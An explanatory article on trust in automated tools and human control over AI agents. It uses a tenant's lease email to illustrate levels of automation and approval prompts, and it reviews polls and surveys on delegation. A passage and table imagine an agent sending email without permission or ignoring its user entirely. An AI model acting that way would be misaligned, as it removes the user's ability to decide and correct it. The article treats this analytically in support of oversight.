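# Trust in autonomous tools and the feeling of being in control of them

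## What it means to be, and to feel, in control of an automated tool

Automation is technology that selects information, makes decisions or controls processes in place of people. Autopilots and factory controllers are long-standing examples. Newer examples are AI agents, which answer questions and also use tools to take actions such as sending email, editing files or buying things. People who hand work to automated tools often want to stay in control of them, even when the tools do the work well. Being in control can mean being able to change what the tool does, or feeling in command of it. Researchers in psychology, engineering and computer science have studied how the ability and the feeling are related, and whether either leads people to trust a tool.

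A tenant gets an email from her landlord offering another year's lease at a higher rent, with an answer due by Friday. She asks an AI agent with access to her mailbox to deal with it. The agent could leave a reply in her drafts folder, show her the reply and wait for permission to send it, send it without telling her, or send it and report afterwards. The wording might be identical in each case, but the agent's authority would differ. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) defines delegation as the transfer of authority to carry out a task. An agent that only drafts has authority to write, while one that sends can commit her to a year's rent.

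### Trust and reliance

In *Trust in automation*, Lee and See (2004) define trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person could be harmed. Risk is part of this definition, so trust would hardly be involved if a bad reply could not harm the tenant.

Reliance is the behaviour of letting the tool do the work. Some earlier researchers had defined trust as a willingness to make oneself vulnerable, or even as the state of being vulnerable. Lee and See object to this because it confuses trust with other things that affect behaviour, such as people's workload and their confidence in their own skill. The tenant may let the agent answer because she is about to board a plane, then worry about the reply during the flight. Or she may trust the agent completely but write the reply herself because typing two lines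 is quicker than giving it instructions. How often people use an agent is therefore a poor measure of how much they trust it.

Trust calibration is how closely a person's trust matches the tool's reliability. Too much trust is overtrust and too little is distrust, and Lee and See give examples of both. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed to intervene after an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. In some paper mills, operators rejected automated controllers and lost their benefits. So a design that raises trust is an improvement only if trust was too low. Calibration can also differ between a tool's functions. For example, the tenant might have good grounds to trust the agent with dates and spelling, but none to trust its judgment of whether the new rent is reasonable.

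### Having control, believing in it, feeling it

Researchers use the terms for control more loosely than those for trust. Bennett, Metatla and colleagues (2023), in *How does HCI Understand Human Agency and Autonomy?*, reviewed 161 papers on human–computer interaction and found that only 58 explicitly defined agency or autonomy. Eighty dealt only with what people could materially do, 46 only with what they experienced, and 33 with both.

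Actual control is the ability to change what the tool does, whether or not the person feels in control. Perceived control is a person's belief that they can steer, stop or change what the tool does. Sense of agency is the experience of causing an action and, through it, its effects. Moore (2016), in *What Is the Sense of Agency and Why Does it Matter?*, distinguishes a feeling of agency, which accompanies voluntary action without conscious thought about it, from a judgement of agency, the explicit conclusion "I did that". The judgement is similar to perceived control, but it is about who caused something rather than what the person can do about the tool. Psychologists measure sense of agency directly, by asking people about it, or indirectly, through intentional binding, the tendency to judge the time between one's own action and its effect as shorter than it was.

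The tenant can have a sense of agency, a belief that she is in control, or actual control without having the other two. Suppose the agent sends its reply at noon whatever she does, and she knows it. If she happens to tap the screen at noon and the "sent" chime follows at once, she feels for a moment as if her tap sent the reply. She has a sense of agency without control or any belief that she has it. Now suppose she once ticked a box marked "ask before sending", but a software update has cleared it and the agent sends the reply while she is out. She wrongly believed she could stop it, and she has no experience of having sent anything. Finally, suppose the agent holds each outgoing message for ten minutes, with a cancel button on a screen she has never opened. She can still stop the reply during that time, although she thinks she can't.

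Actual control does little for people who don't know they have it or don't have time to use it. *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (Shneiderman, 2020) gives a grim example. The user manual for the Boeing 737 MAX did not mention its automated MCAS flight-control system, and the pilots had no training in switching to manual override. Moore gives a harmless example of the opposite error, in which people at a pedestrian crossing press a button that does nothing because a timer runs the lights.

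Formal authority can also be mistaken for control. If the tenant's phone displays "Reply to landlord?" without showing the text of the reply, answering "yes" makes her responsible for words she had no chance to shape. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) warns against this arrangement, using the term "moral crumple zone" for people whose role in the chain is to absorb liability for outcomes they don't meaningfully control.

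It also matters what the person feels in control of. *Reconceptualizing the sense of agency* (Kong, 2026) distinguishes agency over a decision, a bodily movement and an outcome. If the tenant decides to accept the new rent and the agent writes and sends the acceptance, the decision is hers even though she never pressed a key. If the agent recommends accepting, drafts the letter and leaves her only the Send button, she makes the movement, but it is much less clear whose decision it was, and asking her to tap more often would not make it clearer.

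### How much the machine does

The level of automation is how much of the sensing, deciding and acting in a task the machine does. The best-known scale comes from *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a report on remotely controlled undersea vehicles. The table paraphrases the scale's ten levels from the summary that Shneiderman reprints, and adds what each would mean for the landlord's email.

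| Level | What the computer does | The landlord's email |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no assistance | The tenant reads, decides and writes alone |
| 2 | Offers a complete set of options | The agent lists the possible answers: accept, refuse, haggle, ask for time |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | The agent puts forward two of them |
| 4 | Suggests one | The agent drafts an acceptance and leaves it in her drafts folder |
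| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves | The agent shows her the draft and sends it once she agrees |
| 6 | Gives the person limited time to veto, then acts | The agent will send in an hour unless she objects |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | The agent sends the reply and reports |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only if asked | The agent sends, and tells her if she enquires |
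| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if it decides to | The agent sends, and may or may not mention it |
| 10 | Decides everything and ignores the person | The agent handles the lease and takes no instructions |

At levels 7, 8 and 9, the email has already gone, and the levels differ only in what the tenant hears afterwards. A single number therefore has to cover who decides, who acts and who finds out, and it cannot describe an agent that does part of the job alone and part only on request.

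*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) deals with the second problem by dividing a task into four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision or action, and implementing that action. Designers can automate each function to a different level. The agent might find the old lease and compare the rent with that of nearby flats by itself, leave the tenant to make the choice, which is the part she cares about most, and then write and send the answer by itself.

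Shneiderman thinks this refinement keeps the main mistake, which is to assume that more automation must mean less human control. He treats them as two dimensions and argues that designers should often aim for a high level of both. A surgical robot, for example, lets a surgeon make more precise incisions in organs that are hard to reach. He accepts exceptions such as airbags, which have to fire before anyone could intervene. His argument is convincing for steering and stopping, since the tenant's agent could do nearly all the work and still obey her at every turn. It is weaker for the decision itself. If the agent chooses to accept the rent and she has an hour to object, she can only overrule the choice or let it stand, which is different from making it herself. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) distinguishes execution (how much of the task the AI performs), collaboration (how much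 the person stays involved) and leadership (how much the AI directs the activity). The tenant may want a great deal of execution from the agent and hardly any leadership.

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, starts from the user's role instead. Autonomy in this framework is the extent to which developers design an agent to operate without its user's involvement, so it is a choice they can make separately from how capable the agent is. There are five roles:

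- An operator runs the job and calls on the agent for help, say to summarise the old lease.
- A collaborator shares the work, edits the agent's plan directly and can take over at any time.
- A consultant gives feedback and preferences, and can pause the agent or request changes, but may have no way to take over.
- An approver hears from the agent only when it is stuck, needs a password or wants sign-off on a consequential action.
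- An observer can read the activity log and press an emergency off-switch.

The step from collaborator to consultant is larger than it may seem. A collaborator who finds a letter too cold can retype the sentence, while a consultant has to ask the tool for a warmer one and see what it produces.

### When a person can step in

A person can exercise control at four moments, and each demands something different of her.

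The tenant can set limits beforehand. She might forbid the agent to agree to any rent above a certain figure, or not allow it to send email. These limits work while she is asleep, but they cover only what she foresaw. A rule about rent does not stop the agent from accepting a new clause that bans pets. The firmest limit is to withhold a tool. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* gives the example of an agent that may run all day without supervision because it can use only a calculator and so can do very little.

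The tenant can use an approval prompt, which asks the user to allow one specific action before the agent takes it. She then judges the actual letter, whereas to set a limit beforehand she had to anticipate what the letter might say. But she has to be available and read the letter. Something must also trigger the prompt, and *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* lists as an open problem how an agent can reliably tell which actions are consequential enough to ask about.

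She can pause, redirect or stop the agent while it works. This suits long jobs that she can watch. Sending an email is too quick to interrupt, but preparing it may take longer, and she might well want to step in if she sees the agent searching her bank statements for evidence that she can't afford the increase.

Finally, the user can review the agent's work after the fact, inspecting what it has already done and reversing it if necessary. She can see the result instead of having to predict it, but how much the review protects her depends on whether she can undo it. If the agent edited a file and an earlier version was saved, review may protect her as well as approval would. A sent email is an irreversible action, meaning one she cannot reasonably undo, which is why *Assistant or Actor?* (Pochampally, An and Chen, 2026) used it in its experiment. The tenant can write again to withdraw her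 acceptance, but the landlord still has the first letter.

### Why people want control

Researchers often take the value of control for granted. Of the 161 papers Bennett and colleagues examined, 57 left the value of agency or autonomy unclear or only implied. There are at least four reasons to value control, and they are worth distinguishing because different designs would satisfy them.

The most obvious reason to want control is to prevent errors. The tenant fears that the agent will agree to the wrong figure. This reason should matter less as agents become more reliable, provided she can tell that they have.

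She may also want to remain the author of the letter, since it goes out under her name to someone she will have to deal with for another year. A letter that is correct but doesn't sound like her is a partial failure, and letting her rewrite the draft might fix that where greater accuracy won't.

Another reason is to keep the right to decide. It is her home, and she may think nobody else should accept the offer for her, even if she would have accepted it herself. Pochampally and colleagues call the discomfort people feel when an agent acts without permission, even though the result is acceptable, delegation regret. Someone who cares about this may be happy to let the agent do all the writing, as long as it asks first.

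People may also want to do an activity themselves because they value doing it. Shneiderman's examples are riding a bicycle, playing the piano, baking and playing with children. Few people feel this way about writing to a landlord, but a tenant who is learning the landlord's language might want the practice, which she would not get by approving messages the tool wrote.

### Four claims about control

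Arguments for keeping people in control of automated tools tend to treat four separate claims as one: that people want control, that having control makes them feel in control, that feeling in control makes them trust or use the tool, and that the feeling matches real protection.

A well-known rule of interface design shows how easily being in control and feeling in control merge. *The experience of agency in human-computer interactions* (Limerick, Coyle and Moore, 2014) recounts the rule, under which designers should support an "internal locus of control" because users "strongly desire the sense that they are in charge". A designer could give users that sense without any actual control by adding a well-placed button that does nothing, and the rule as worded would hardly exclude this.

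Each claim needs its own evidence. If the tenant tells a pollster that she wants to approve every email, her answer is evidence of what she wants, but not of how she will feel about the twentieth prompt of the day. She may have control without feeling it, as with the cancel button she never found. She can also feel entirely in command of an agent without trusting it, because she considers it incompetent, and frequent requests for permission might even remind her that it makes mistakes. Trust and use also need separate measures, for the reasons Lee and See give.

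The match between feeling and protection is the hardest of the four to establish, because a questionnaire about feelings can't show whether someone is protected. A tenant who skims each email draft and taps "approve" may feel fully in charge. To find out whether she is protected, someone would have to put the wrong rent in a draft and see whether she stops the email.

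## What opinion polls say about control over AI agents

Opinion polls mainly measure whether people want control. The strongest sample comes from the Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan American research organisation that recruits its survey panel by drawing home addresses at random. It surveyed 5,023 US adults between 9 and 15 June 2025. *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (Kennedy, Yam and colleagues, 2025) reports that 61% wanted more control over the use of AI in their lives, 17% were comfortable with the control they had and 21% were not sure. In August 2024 the figures were 55%, 19% and 26%, so most of the rise was matched by a fall in the share who were unsure. But the response rate was only 3%, counting everyone who declined to join the panel or later dropped out, and weighting can correct only for the differences between respondents and the public that Pew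 knows about.

Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 173* (2025) asked people how they felt about their own say over the part AI plays in their lives. They could answer that they were comfortable, that they would like more control, or that they were not sure, but there was no option for less. The only explanation of AI they saw was that it learns tasks humans typically do, such as recognising speech or pictures. Some may have been thinking of an employer's screening software, others of the videos an app recommends. The 61% who wanted more control are therefore good evidence that many Americans want more say over AI, but hardly any evidence about whether they want an AI agent to ask before it sends an email.

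Adults under 30 and those aged 65 and over were equally likely to want more control over whether AI is part of their lives (59%), although 74% of the older group thought they had little or no control, compared with 42% of the younger group. This doesn't fit the explanation that people want more control because they feel they have little. The younger adults were more often comfortable with the control they had (29% against 7%) and less often unsure (12% against 32%). Unfamiliarity with AI doesn't seem to be the only reason for wanting more control either, since Pew Research Center's *Artificial intelligence in daily life* found that AI experts, like the public, largely wanted more.

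*Americans want transparency when AI is used in their healthcare* (Yam, Pasquini and Kikuchi, 2026) is Pew's closest follow-up in 2026 and reports a survey of 3,488 US adults from 22 to 28 June. In it, 63% wanted more say over whether AI is used in their care, 21% were comfortable with the say they had and 16% were not sure. These figures are close to those of 2025, but in healthcare the doctor picks the tool, and 46% of respondents did not know whether their providers had ever used AI on them. Someone who gives her own agent a job at least knows she is using it and can decide not to.

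### Letting AI decide

Pew also asked whether AI will ever reach a point where people would trust it to make important decisions for them. In Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel W173* (2025), 13% said yes, the same share as in 2024. The share who said no fell from 63% to 54%, and the share who were unsure rose from 23% to 33%, so some people seem to have moved from "no" to "unsure". Far more people, 73%, would let AI assist with day-to-day tasks at least a little, though only 13% would let it assist a lot.

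Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reports a survey of 5,154 US adults in July 2026. Fewer than one in 10 would let AI decide, without human supervision, who gets a job, a loan, a college place, parole or an earlier slot for a medical procedure. The figure was higher in a poll of 1,126 US citizens by the polling company YouGov about a week earlier, in which 25% said they definitely or probably would let AI decide, without human oversight, whether they got a mortgage or loan.

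Both surveys used people who sign up to answer questions online, so random sampling in one of them cannot explain the gap. The answer options are a more likely cause. Rutgers separately counted people who would let AI assist but not make the final decision (34% for hiring), an answer that someone mildly in favour of AI could choose. YouGov reported only how willing people were to let AI do the whole task, so the same person might well have answered "probably".

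These questions also concern the power a bank or an employer holds over the respondent. A person could object to a machine deciding on her loan application and still be happy for an agent to fill it in.

### Why polls on agents seem to contradict each other

Poll results vary much more when the questions are about agents. *UK embraces AI at scale* (2026), a press release from the accounting and consulting firm EY, reported that 14% of 1,000 UK consumers would be comfortable relying on fully autonomous, agent-led systems. The same year, PYMNTS, a publisher that covers the payments industry, ran the headline *70% of Consumers Say Yes to AI Agents for Shopping*. Part of the gap could be a difference between Britain and America, but the questions differ so much that both results could be right.

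The PYMNTS figures come from PYMNTS Intelligence's *From Assistive to Agentic AI* (2026), which surveyed 2,299 US adults in November and December 2025. The table compares that survey with the UK result, a question from EY's *As AI moves from advice to authority, who defines its limits?* (2026), which covers 18,152 people in 23 markets, another question from YouGov's June poll, and Forrester's *Consumers Aren’t Ready To Delegate Payments To AI Agents*. Forrester sells research to businesses.

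| Poll | What people rated | What the AI would do | The person's part | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PYMNTS Intelligence | Interest | Handle grocery shopping and meal planning | Preferences and constraints; approval not specified | 69% at least somewhat interested |
| EY, 23 markets | Preference among three options | Shop online for household items | Depends on the option chosen | 19% autonomous AI, 46% AI as an assistant, 36% no AI |
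| YouGov | Willingness | Negotiate the price of a major purchase | No human review or oversight | 28% definitely or probably would |
| Forrester | Comfort | Complete a purchase and pay | Spending limits and rules set in advance | Three-quarters uncomfortable |
| EY, UK | Comfort | Not specified | None implied by "fully autonomous" | 14% comfortable |

Interest is the easiest of these to express. People who are curious about what such an assistant can do might call themselves somewhat interested, and PYMNTS included those answers in its count. Being comfortable relying on an agent means accepting that it will act and may make mistakes, so asking about comfort is much closer to asking about trust in Lee and See's sense. Even so, some of the shoppers who told Forrester they were uneasy might let an agent pay if it saved them an afternoon.

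EY's question about household shopping is the most informative of the five because respondents had to choose between help and full delegation. Its results could be accurately reported as 65% willing to use AI to shop, or as about four in five unwilling to let it shop alone. Preferences also varied by task, with 36% preferring autonomous AI for redeeming discounts and loyalty offers but only 14% for investment decisions. The UK question named no task, so its results would hide any such difference. EY's examples of autonomous AI elsewhere include self-driving taxis, so some of the people who said they were uncomfortable may have been picturing a car.

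PYMNTS also asked about the final purchase, and 49% of interested consumers would let an agent make both routine purchases and large ones that need research. If the interested group was about 70% of the sample, that is roughly a third of all adults. The figure leaves out people who would hand over only routine purchases, so it probably understates willingness to let an agent make those.

It is also unclear how many of the people who said yes to PYMNTS Intelligence's scenario expected the agent to ask first. PYMNTS described an assistant that monitors a person's habits, spots needs before she does and carries out the whole task. But it also reported that trust increased when people could approve actions beforehand, undo them or call in a human. Someone could therefore say yes while imagining a final screen with a "buy" button. That would be level 5 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale, well below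 an agent that buys and then reports. Forrester ruled out this reading by specifying that the agent would pay on its own. Limits set in advance were evidently not enough to put most people at ease, and Forrester's respondents also asked for the ability to approve purchases.

YouGov's wording goes furthest in the other direction, since it excludes any "human review or oversight". In its poll, 28% said they would let AI handle their calls and messages and reply for them on those terms, which is very close to the tenant's case. She might be content not to read every reply but still object if nobody could check any of them.

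Similar figures can also measure different things. EY's *Autonomous AI is no longer theoretical as adoption grows* (2026), a press release issued in Singapore on the same day as the British one, reports that 15% of people had already used AI that acts on their behalf in the past six months. That figure doesn't measure whether they were comfortable with it, so it doesn't show that people in the two countries feel much the same about agents.

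### Who paid, and what they sell

The organisations behind the agent polls all have something to sell. EY advises companies on AI, and its global report ends with recommendations for business leaders. PYMNTS publishes news and conducts research for large firms. Its January report names no outside sponsor, but Visa Acceptance Solutions commissioned another of its studies of shopping agents, the *2026 Global Digital Shopping Index* (PYMNTS Intelligence, 2026). PYMNTS states that it kept full editorial control over that study. Forrester gives its full results only to clients.

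A firm that sells advice can use discouraging poll results to attract clients as well as encouraging ones, so its commercial interest doesn't show which way its numbers might be biased. EY presented the 14% in Britain as an opportunity for organisations to build confidence, and the 16% of people worldwide who had used autonomous AI as a shift "too big for companies to ignore".

The commercial interest is easier to see in the headlines. PYMNTS headed one article with 70% saying yes to agents for shopping, but 70% is the share who were at least somewhat interested in using one for travel planning. The grocery figure is 69%, so the number is nearly right, but "say yes" is a generous description of that interest. A later case is worse. PYMNTS Intelligence's *The Pay Later Ecosystem Report*, made with the instalment-payment company Splitit, includes the line that 61% of consumers would let AI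 pick their pay-later options. In PYMNTS's *61% of Consumers Would Consider AI-Recommended Financing*, the same 61% would consider an AI assistant's recommendation for at least one common type of purchase, which leaves the choice with the shopper.

### Answers from people who have never used an agent

Most people answer these questions without recent experience of AI agents. In EY's survey, 84% had not used AI that acted for them in the previous six months. *Americans are increasingly using AI bots* (Guskin and Schreier, 2026), an ABC News report, cites Pew figures showing that only 49% of US adults had ever used a chatbot. When Pew Research Center (2026) asked Americans an open-ended question in a survey about AI, almost nobody mentioned agents.

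When pollsters ask people whether they would let AI answer their messages, those without experience have to imagine how good the replies would be, how often they would have to correct them and how they would feel about it. They may be wrong about all of this, in either direction. Their answers are reasonable evidence of how they would react to an offer to try an agent tomorrow, but weak evidence of what they would want after using one for a month. Records of actual use are better evidence of that.

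People who use AI more often are much more willing to let it act on its own. In YouGov's poll, 52% of people who use AI tools at least daily would let AI negotiate a major purchase without oversight, compared with 8% of those who never use them. Using AI may make people less cautious, but people who like handing things over probably took up AI sooner, and a single poll cannot separate the two explanations. Daily use of a chatbot also differs from experience with an agent that spends money.

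In EY's survey, more than a third of people who do not use AI at all would trust an autonomous system to resolve a customer service problem, and 34% of all respondents preferred one for that job. Non-users look about as willing as everyone else on this task, which complicates the pattern. Perhaps their dislike of waiting on hold influenced their answers more than their view of the agent's competence.

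Few of these polls cover why people want control, but PYMNTS Intelligence's *The New AI Handshake* (2026) does. In its March 2026 survey of 2,111 US adults, 41% preferred to call on AI themselves, 36% preferred AI that offers information unprompted, and 23% had no preference. The preference for unprompted AI ranged from 21% among baby boomers and older people to 48% among Generation Z. Among those who preferred to call on AI themselves, 74% said they wanted to keep control over when AI is involved, and only 20% said they lacked confidence that it would get things right.

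If that holds for agents, making them more accurate would satisfy only a minority of the people who want to stay in charge. But the evidence is thin. The survey was about AI that volunteers information, which is much less intrusive than an agent that acts, and wanting "control over when AI is involved" nearly restates the preference it is supposed to explain. A better test would be to tell people that the agent will do a particular job as well as they would, then ask whether they still want to approve the result.

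## Which tasks people are willing to hand over

People might want to keep part of a task for themselves even if they were sure an agent could do it. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* reports a survey that comes close to testing this. Between April and July 2026, 289 US adults imagined an AI system that could do a task completely, and said how much of the task they would want it to do. The options were none, a little, a moderate amount, a lot or the entire amount, scored from 0 to 4. An AI that can do a whole task could still do it badly, so worries about mistakes may have affected the answers.

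The researchers wrote 45 scenarios, five for each of nine areas of life. Each respondent rated one randomly chosen scenario from each area, giving 2,601 ratings in total. Since the same people rated every area, differences between the areas can't be due to who answered. But the respondents were not typical Americans. All of them had used AI, 62% had a positive attitude towards it, and 54% used language models, the technology behind chatbots, at least once a day. Their scores probably overstate how much the public would hand over, so the order of the areas may be a better guide to public opinion than the scores.

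### From booking flights to emotional support

| Area of life | Average score (0 to 4) | Two of the five scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Travel | 2.40 | Booking flights and hotels; chasing lost baggage |
| Communication | 2.37 | Drafting messages; scheduling appointments |
| Learning | 2.26 | Practising a language; making flashcards |
| Household | 2.09 | Finding recipes; adjusting heating and lighting |
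| Personal finance | 2.07 | Cancelling unused subscriptions; adjusting a budget |
| Workplace | 1.96 | Sorting receipts for reimbursement; assessing job applicants |
| Physical health | 1.95 | Looking for explanations of symptoms; planning workouts |
| Creative work | 1.93 | Writing stories or articles; editing video |
| Mental health | 1.51 | Keeping a journal; finding ways to cope with stress |

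The average over all ratings was about 2.06, or "a moderate amount". Travel and mental health are at opposite ends of the list but differ by less than one step on the scale.

Respondents wanted the AI to do "the entire amount" of a task in 15% of ratings and "none" of it in 16%. These are shares of ratings rather than of people, so the same respondent may have chosen "the entire amount" for translation and "none" for journaling. "The entire amount" was most common in communication, at 25%, and "none" was most common in mental health, at 32%.

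Personal finance had a middling average score, but it had the third-highest share of "the entire amount" (17%) and the second-highest share of "none" (19%). Perhaps people disagree about money, or they would happily let an agent cancel a forgotten subscription but not touch their budget. With only about 58 ratings for each scenario, the researchers did not try to compare individual tasks.

The question also means different things in different areas. Only 10% of ratings for learning tasks were "none", the lowest share of all, yet respondents thought these tasks needed more collaboration with the AI than most. A high score for a learning task probably means that people want the AI to teach them more than to do the task for them, since it can write flashcards but can't learn Spanish on their behalf.

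For the tenant with the landlord's email, the closest scenario was drafting messages, emails and chat replies. If she answered "the entire amount", she might want the agent to write the whole letter and leave it in her drafts folder, or to settle the lease without her. The score measures how much of the work she would give up, not whether the agent may commit her to anything. The researchers identified this authority as a separate matter only when they read what people wrote in their own words.

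### Trust in agents, people and teams

Respondents rated how much they trusted three kinds of helper to complete each task, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (completely). An AI agent averaged 3.02, a human worker 3.41 and a human-AI team 3.43.

This comparison is between an autonomous agent and another person, such as a travel agent, and handing a job to either means giving up some control. The figures therefore show how people rank helpers, not how they would rank an autonomous agent against themselves. Someone who scores the autonomous agent and the human worker at 3 each may still think she would do the job better herself.

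Respondents trusted the team 0.41 points more than the agent alone, but only 0.02 points more than the human worker alone. They seem to have trusted the team because there was a person in it. But the question did not specify what that person does, or even whether it is the respondent. Some may have pictured an accountant who checks every figure, others a clerk who clicks "approve" all day. A company that offers the second arrangement can't assume it would earn the same trust as the first.

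People were also cautious about letting an AI lead such a team. Asked how much they would want it to take a leading role, they gave an average rating of 2.65 on a scale from 1 to 5, between "a little" and "a moderate amount".

### What goes with wanting more automation

The researchers used regression to find out which attitudes go with a wish for more automation. Regression estimates how much two ratings of desired automation would differ if they were one point apart on one other measure, such as trust, and equal on the rest of the measures in the model. Their version accounts for the fact that one person's nine ratings tend to be similar.

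Trust in the agent had by far the strongest association with desired automation, which was 0.47 points higher for each additional point of trust. It was 0.20 points higher for each additional point of wanting the AI to lead, and 0.07 points higher for each additional point of expected savings. People who had already used AI for the task scored 0.16 points higher than people who had not. Desired automation was 0.08 points lower for each additional point of worry that life would become less exciting or fulfilling if an AI could do the task.

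To work out a prediction by hand, suppose Ana and Ben both rate the drafting of messages and differ, among the factors in the model, only in how much they trust the agent. Ana trusts it a little (2 out of 5) and wants it to do a moderate amount of the drafting (2 on the scale from 0 to 4). Ben trusts it a lot (4 out of 5).

- Ben has two more points of trust, which adds 2 × 0.473 = 0.946. His predicted score is 2.95, almost exactly "a lot".
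- Now suppose Ben is very worried about losing fulfilment (4 out of 5) and Ana is not worried at all (1). That takes off 3 × 0.077 = 0.231 and leaves 2.72.
- If Ana has used AI to draft messages before and Ben hasn't, he loses another 0.164 and ends at 2.55.

So the model predicts that Ben will want more automation than Ana, even though his worry and inexperience both lower the prediction. This is an average for people like Ben, and any one of them could answer differently. It also assumes that the step from "none" to "a little" is as large as the step from "a lot" to "the entire amount". The researchers repeated the analysis without that assumption and found the same pattern: each additional point of trust roughly tripled the odds of a higher answer.

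Average trust in the agent was 3.32 for travel and 2.49 for mental health. If the figure of 0.47 held between areas of life as well as within them, this gap in trust would explain roughly 0.39 of the 0.89-point difference between the automation scores for travel and mental health, or a bit less than half. People's reluctance to let an AI handle their emotional life seems to involve more than doubts about its ability.

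Privacy concern didn't help predict automation preferences once the model had accounted for trust and the other measures. The estimate was 0.003 for each point of concern, so the most and least worried respondents would differ by about a hundredth of a point. This doesn't show that people don't mind what happens to their data, because the model compares people with equal trust. Someone who fears that an agent will leak her bank details may well trust it less, and the model would remove that effect.

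How much teamwork people thought a task needed also had no association with how much of it they wanted the AI to do, other things being equal. This fits Shneiderman's view that control and automation are separate dimensions.

### Why trust may not be the cause

The researchers recorded each person's answers about trust and delegation within a few minutes of each other, and didn't change anyone's trust. The survey therefore can't show that a company which raises trust by one point will get half a point more delegation.

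One problem is that the questions always came in the same order. For each task, respondents said how much they wanted to automate in item 5 and rated their trust in the agent in item 17. Someone who has just said she wants to automate all of her travel booking may call the agent trustworthy to be consistent, in which case her preference produced the trust rating.

Other factors could also raise both answers. Someone whose agent has booked three trips without a mistake has reason to trust it and to want it to book the fourth. Someone who hates chasing airlines may want to be rid of the task and judge any helper generously. Some people also give higher ratings than others, whatever the question. The model adjusts for a respondent's general attitude to AI and for earlier use of AI on the task, but not for how well that earlier use went.

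The two questions also overlap in meaning, because trusting an agent to complete a task "for you" is close to being willing to let it do so. Lee and See's distinction between an attitude and a behaviour is hard to maintain when people report both by ticking boxes on a screen.

Asking people what they would pay is a slightly stricter test of willingness because it introduces a cost. Each extra point of trust raised the odds that respondents would pay anything for a one-off service by 45%, but among those who would pay, trust was not linked to the amount. Respondents did not actually have to pay what they offered. The median was $10, and one respondent offered $200,000.

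What people mean by trust in AI is also uncertain. *The Influence of Different Types of Trust, Perceived Objectivity, and Perceived Risk* compares several kinds of trust with how much AI involvement people prefer in subjective and objective tasks. People who generally believe in the goodwill and honesty of others expressed both less trust in AI and less distrust of it. The researchers suggest that respondents read the distrust questions as being about humans who program AI to do harm. If so, those questions partly measured opinions of the people who make AI. The study also examined social trust, which in research on risk usually means trust in the people or institutions responsible for a technology. People with more social trust also trusted AI more, but social trust was not directly associated with how much AI involvement they preferred in a task.

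An experiment would be more convincing. Researchers could randomly assign people to see either a good or a poor record for an agent, then measure how much of a real task each group hands over.

### What people ask for in their own words

Anyone who wanted the AI to do at least a little of a task also described how it should do so. The researchers sorted 2,156 usable answers by the features people asked for, and an answer could fall into several categories. In about 66% of answers, people asked for assistance, such as suggestions, explanations or reminders. In 48%, they asked the AI to carry out the task or produce the finished result. Only 8.8% of answers explicitly included some form of human oversight, such as reviewing the work, approving it or making the final decision.

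The last figure complicates the case that people want to stay in control. Most Americans in Pew's poll wanted more control over AI, but only 8.8% of the answers in this study mentioned checking the AI's work. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* concludes that respondents "often" favoured an arrangement in which the AI does much of the work and a person retains involvement, oversight or final authority. One respondent, for example, wanted an agent to find appointment times but "ask for my approval before confirming any appointment". But 8.8% is weak support for saying that people "often" wanted oversight, and the conclusion depends on counting requests for assistance as a wish to stay involved.

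That may be a fair way to count many of them, since someone who asks for three restaurant suggestions will choose the restaurant herself and has no need to demand a veto. Assistance and execution appeared together in 25.6% of answers, so about 41% asked for assistance without execution and about 22% for execution without assistance. Oversight matters most to the people who asked for execution, with or without assistance, because they want an AI that acts.

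People who didn't mention oversight may still want it. They were asked how the AI should perform the task, and may have taken for granted that they could stop it. Offering "more control" as a poll answer reminds people of something they might not have brought up. The 8.8% is therefore closer to a minimum, because it counts only the answers that mentioned oversight unprompted. People who wanted no automation never saw the question, and they may care most about control.

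Even so, the figure suggests that control is not everyone's first concern. When people well disposed to AI consider a particular chore, they seem to think first about getting it done. Whether they want the AI to act or assist depends on the chore. People asked the AI to act in 77% of answers about scheduling appointments, but asked for assistance in 92% of answers about support in emotional distress.

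A few people wanted to see evidence after the agent acted rather than approve the action beforehand. One would let an agent cancel a subscription as long as it could "show [them] proof that it did". That may be all the control the person needs for this task, since they can usually subscribe again.

### How much human involvement workers think a task needs

*Future of Work with AI Agents* (Shao, Zope and colleagues, 2025) reports ratings from 1,500 US workers on 844 tasks in 104 occupations, collected between January and May 2025. The researchers took the tasks from a US Department of Labor database and kept only those that people can do on a computer. Workers rated only tasks they had done themselves, so they drew on experience rather than imagining the work. Before rating the tasks, they talked about their working day in a recorded interview and considered how much they enjoyed each task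 and whether they feared losing their job.

For 46% of the tasks, their average wish for automation was above the midpoint of the scale, and their most common reason was to free up time for more valuable work. To look beyond whether to automate a task, the researchers devised the Human Agency Scale, which has five levels of human involvement. The table paraphrases the levels and applies them to the tenant's reply.

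| Level | The human's part in the task | The landlord's email |
|---|---|---|
| H1 | None; the agent does it alone | The agent can handle the reply without her |
| H2 | A little input gets the best result | The agent does better if she states her highest rent |
| H3 | Equal partnership; the two do better together than either would alone | She knows the landlord, the agent knows local rents, and the joint letter beats either one's |
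| H4 | The agent needs human input to succeed | The agent can't finish until she explains a promise the landlord made in person |
| H5 | The agent can't function without continuous involvement | She has to guide it sentence by sentence |

At levels H2 and H3 of the Human Agency Scale, the person's contribution improves the result, while at H4 and H5 the task fails without her. Shao and colleagues stress that a higher level is not a better one. Unlike Sheridan and Verplank's scale, theirs does not cover who decides or who finds out. If an agent can write the tenant's reply alone, the task is H1, even if the agent waits for her permission to send it. If she wants control because she has a right to decide about her own home, no level of the scale captures that.

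Fifty-two AI experts, including researchers and practitioners, rated the same tasks on the same scale, according to what AI could do at the time. The level most workers chose matched the level most experts chose for 26.9% of tasks. For 47.5%, workers chose a higher level, meaning that they wanted more human involvement, or thought the task needed more, than the experts considered necessary. For the remaining quarter or so, the experts chose the higher level.

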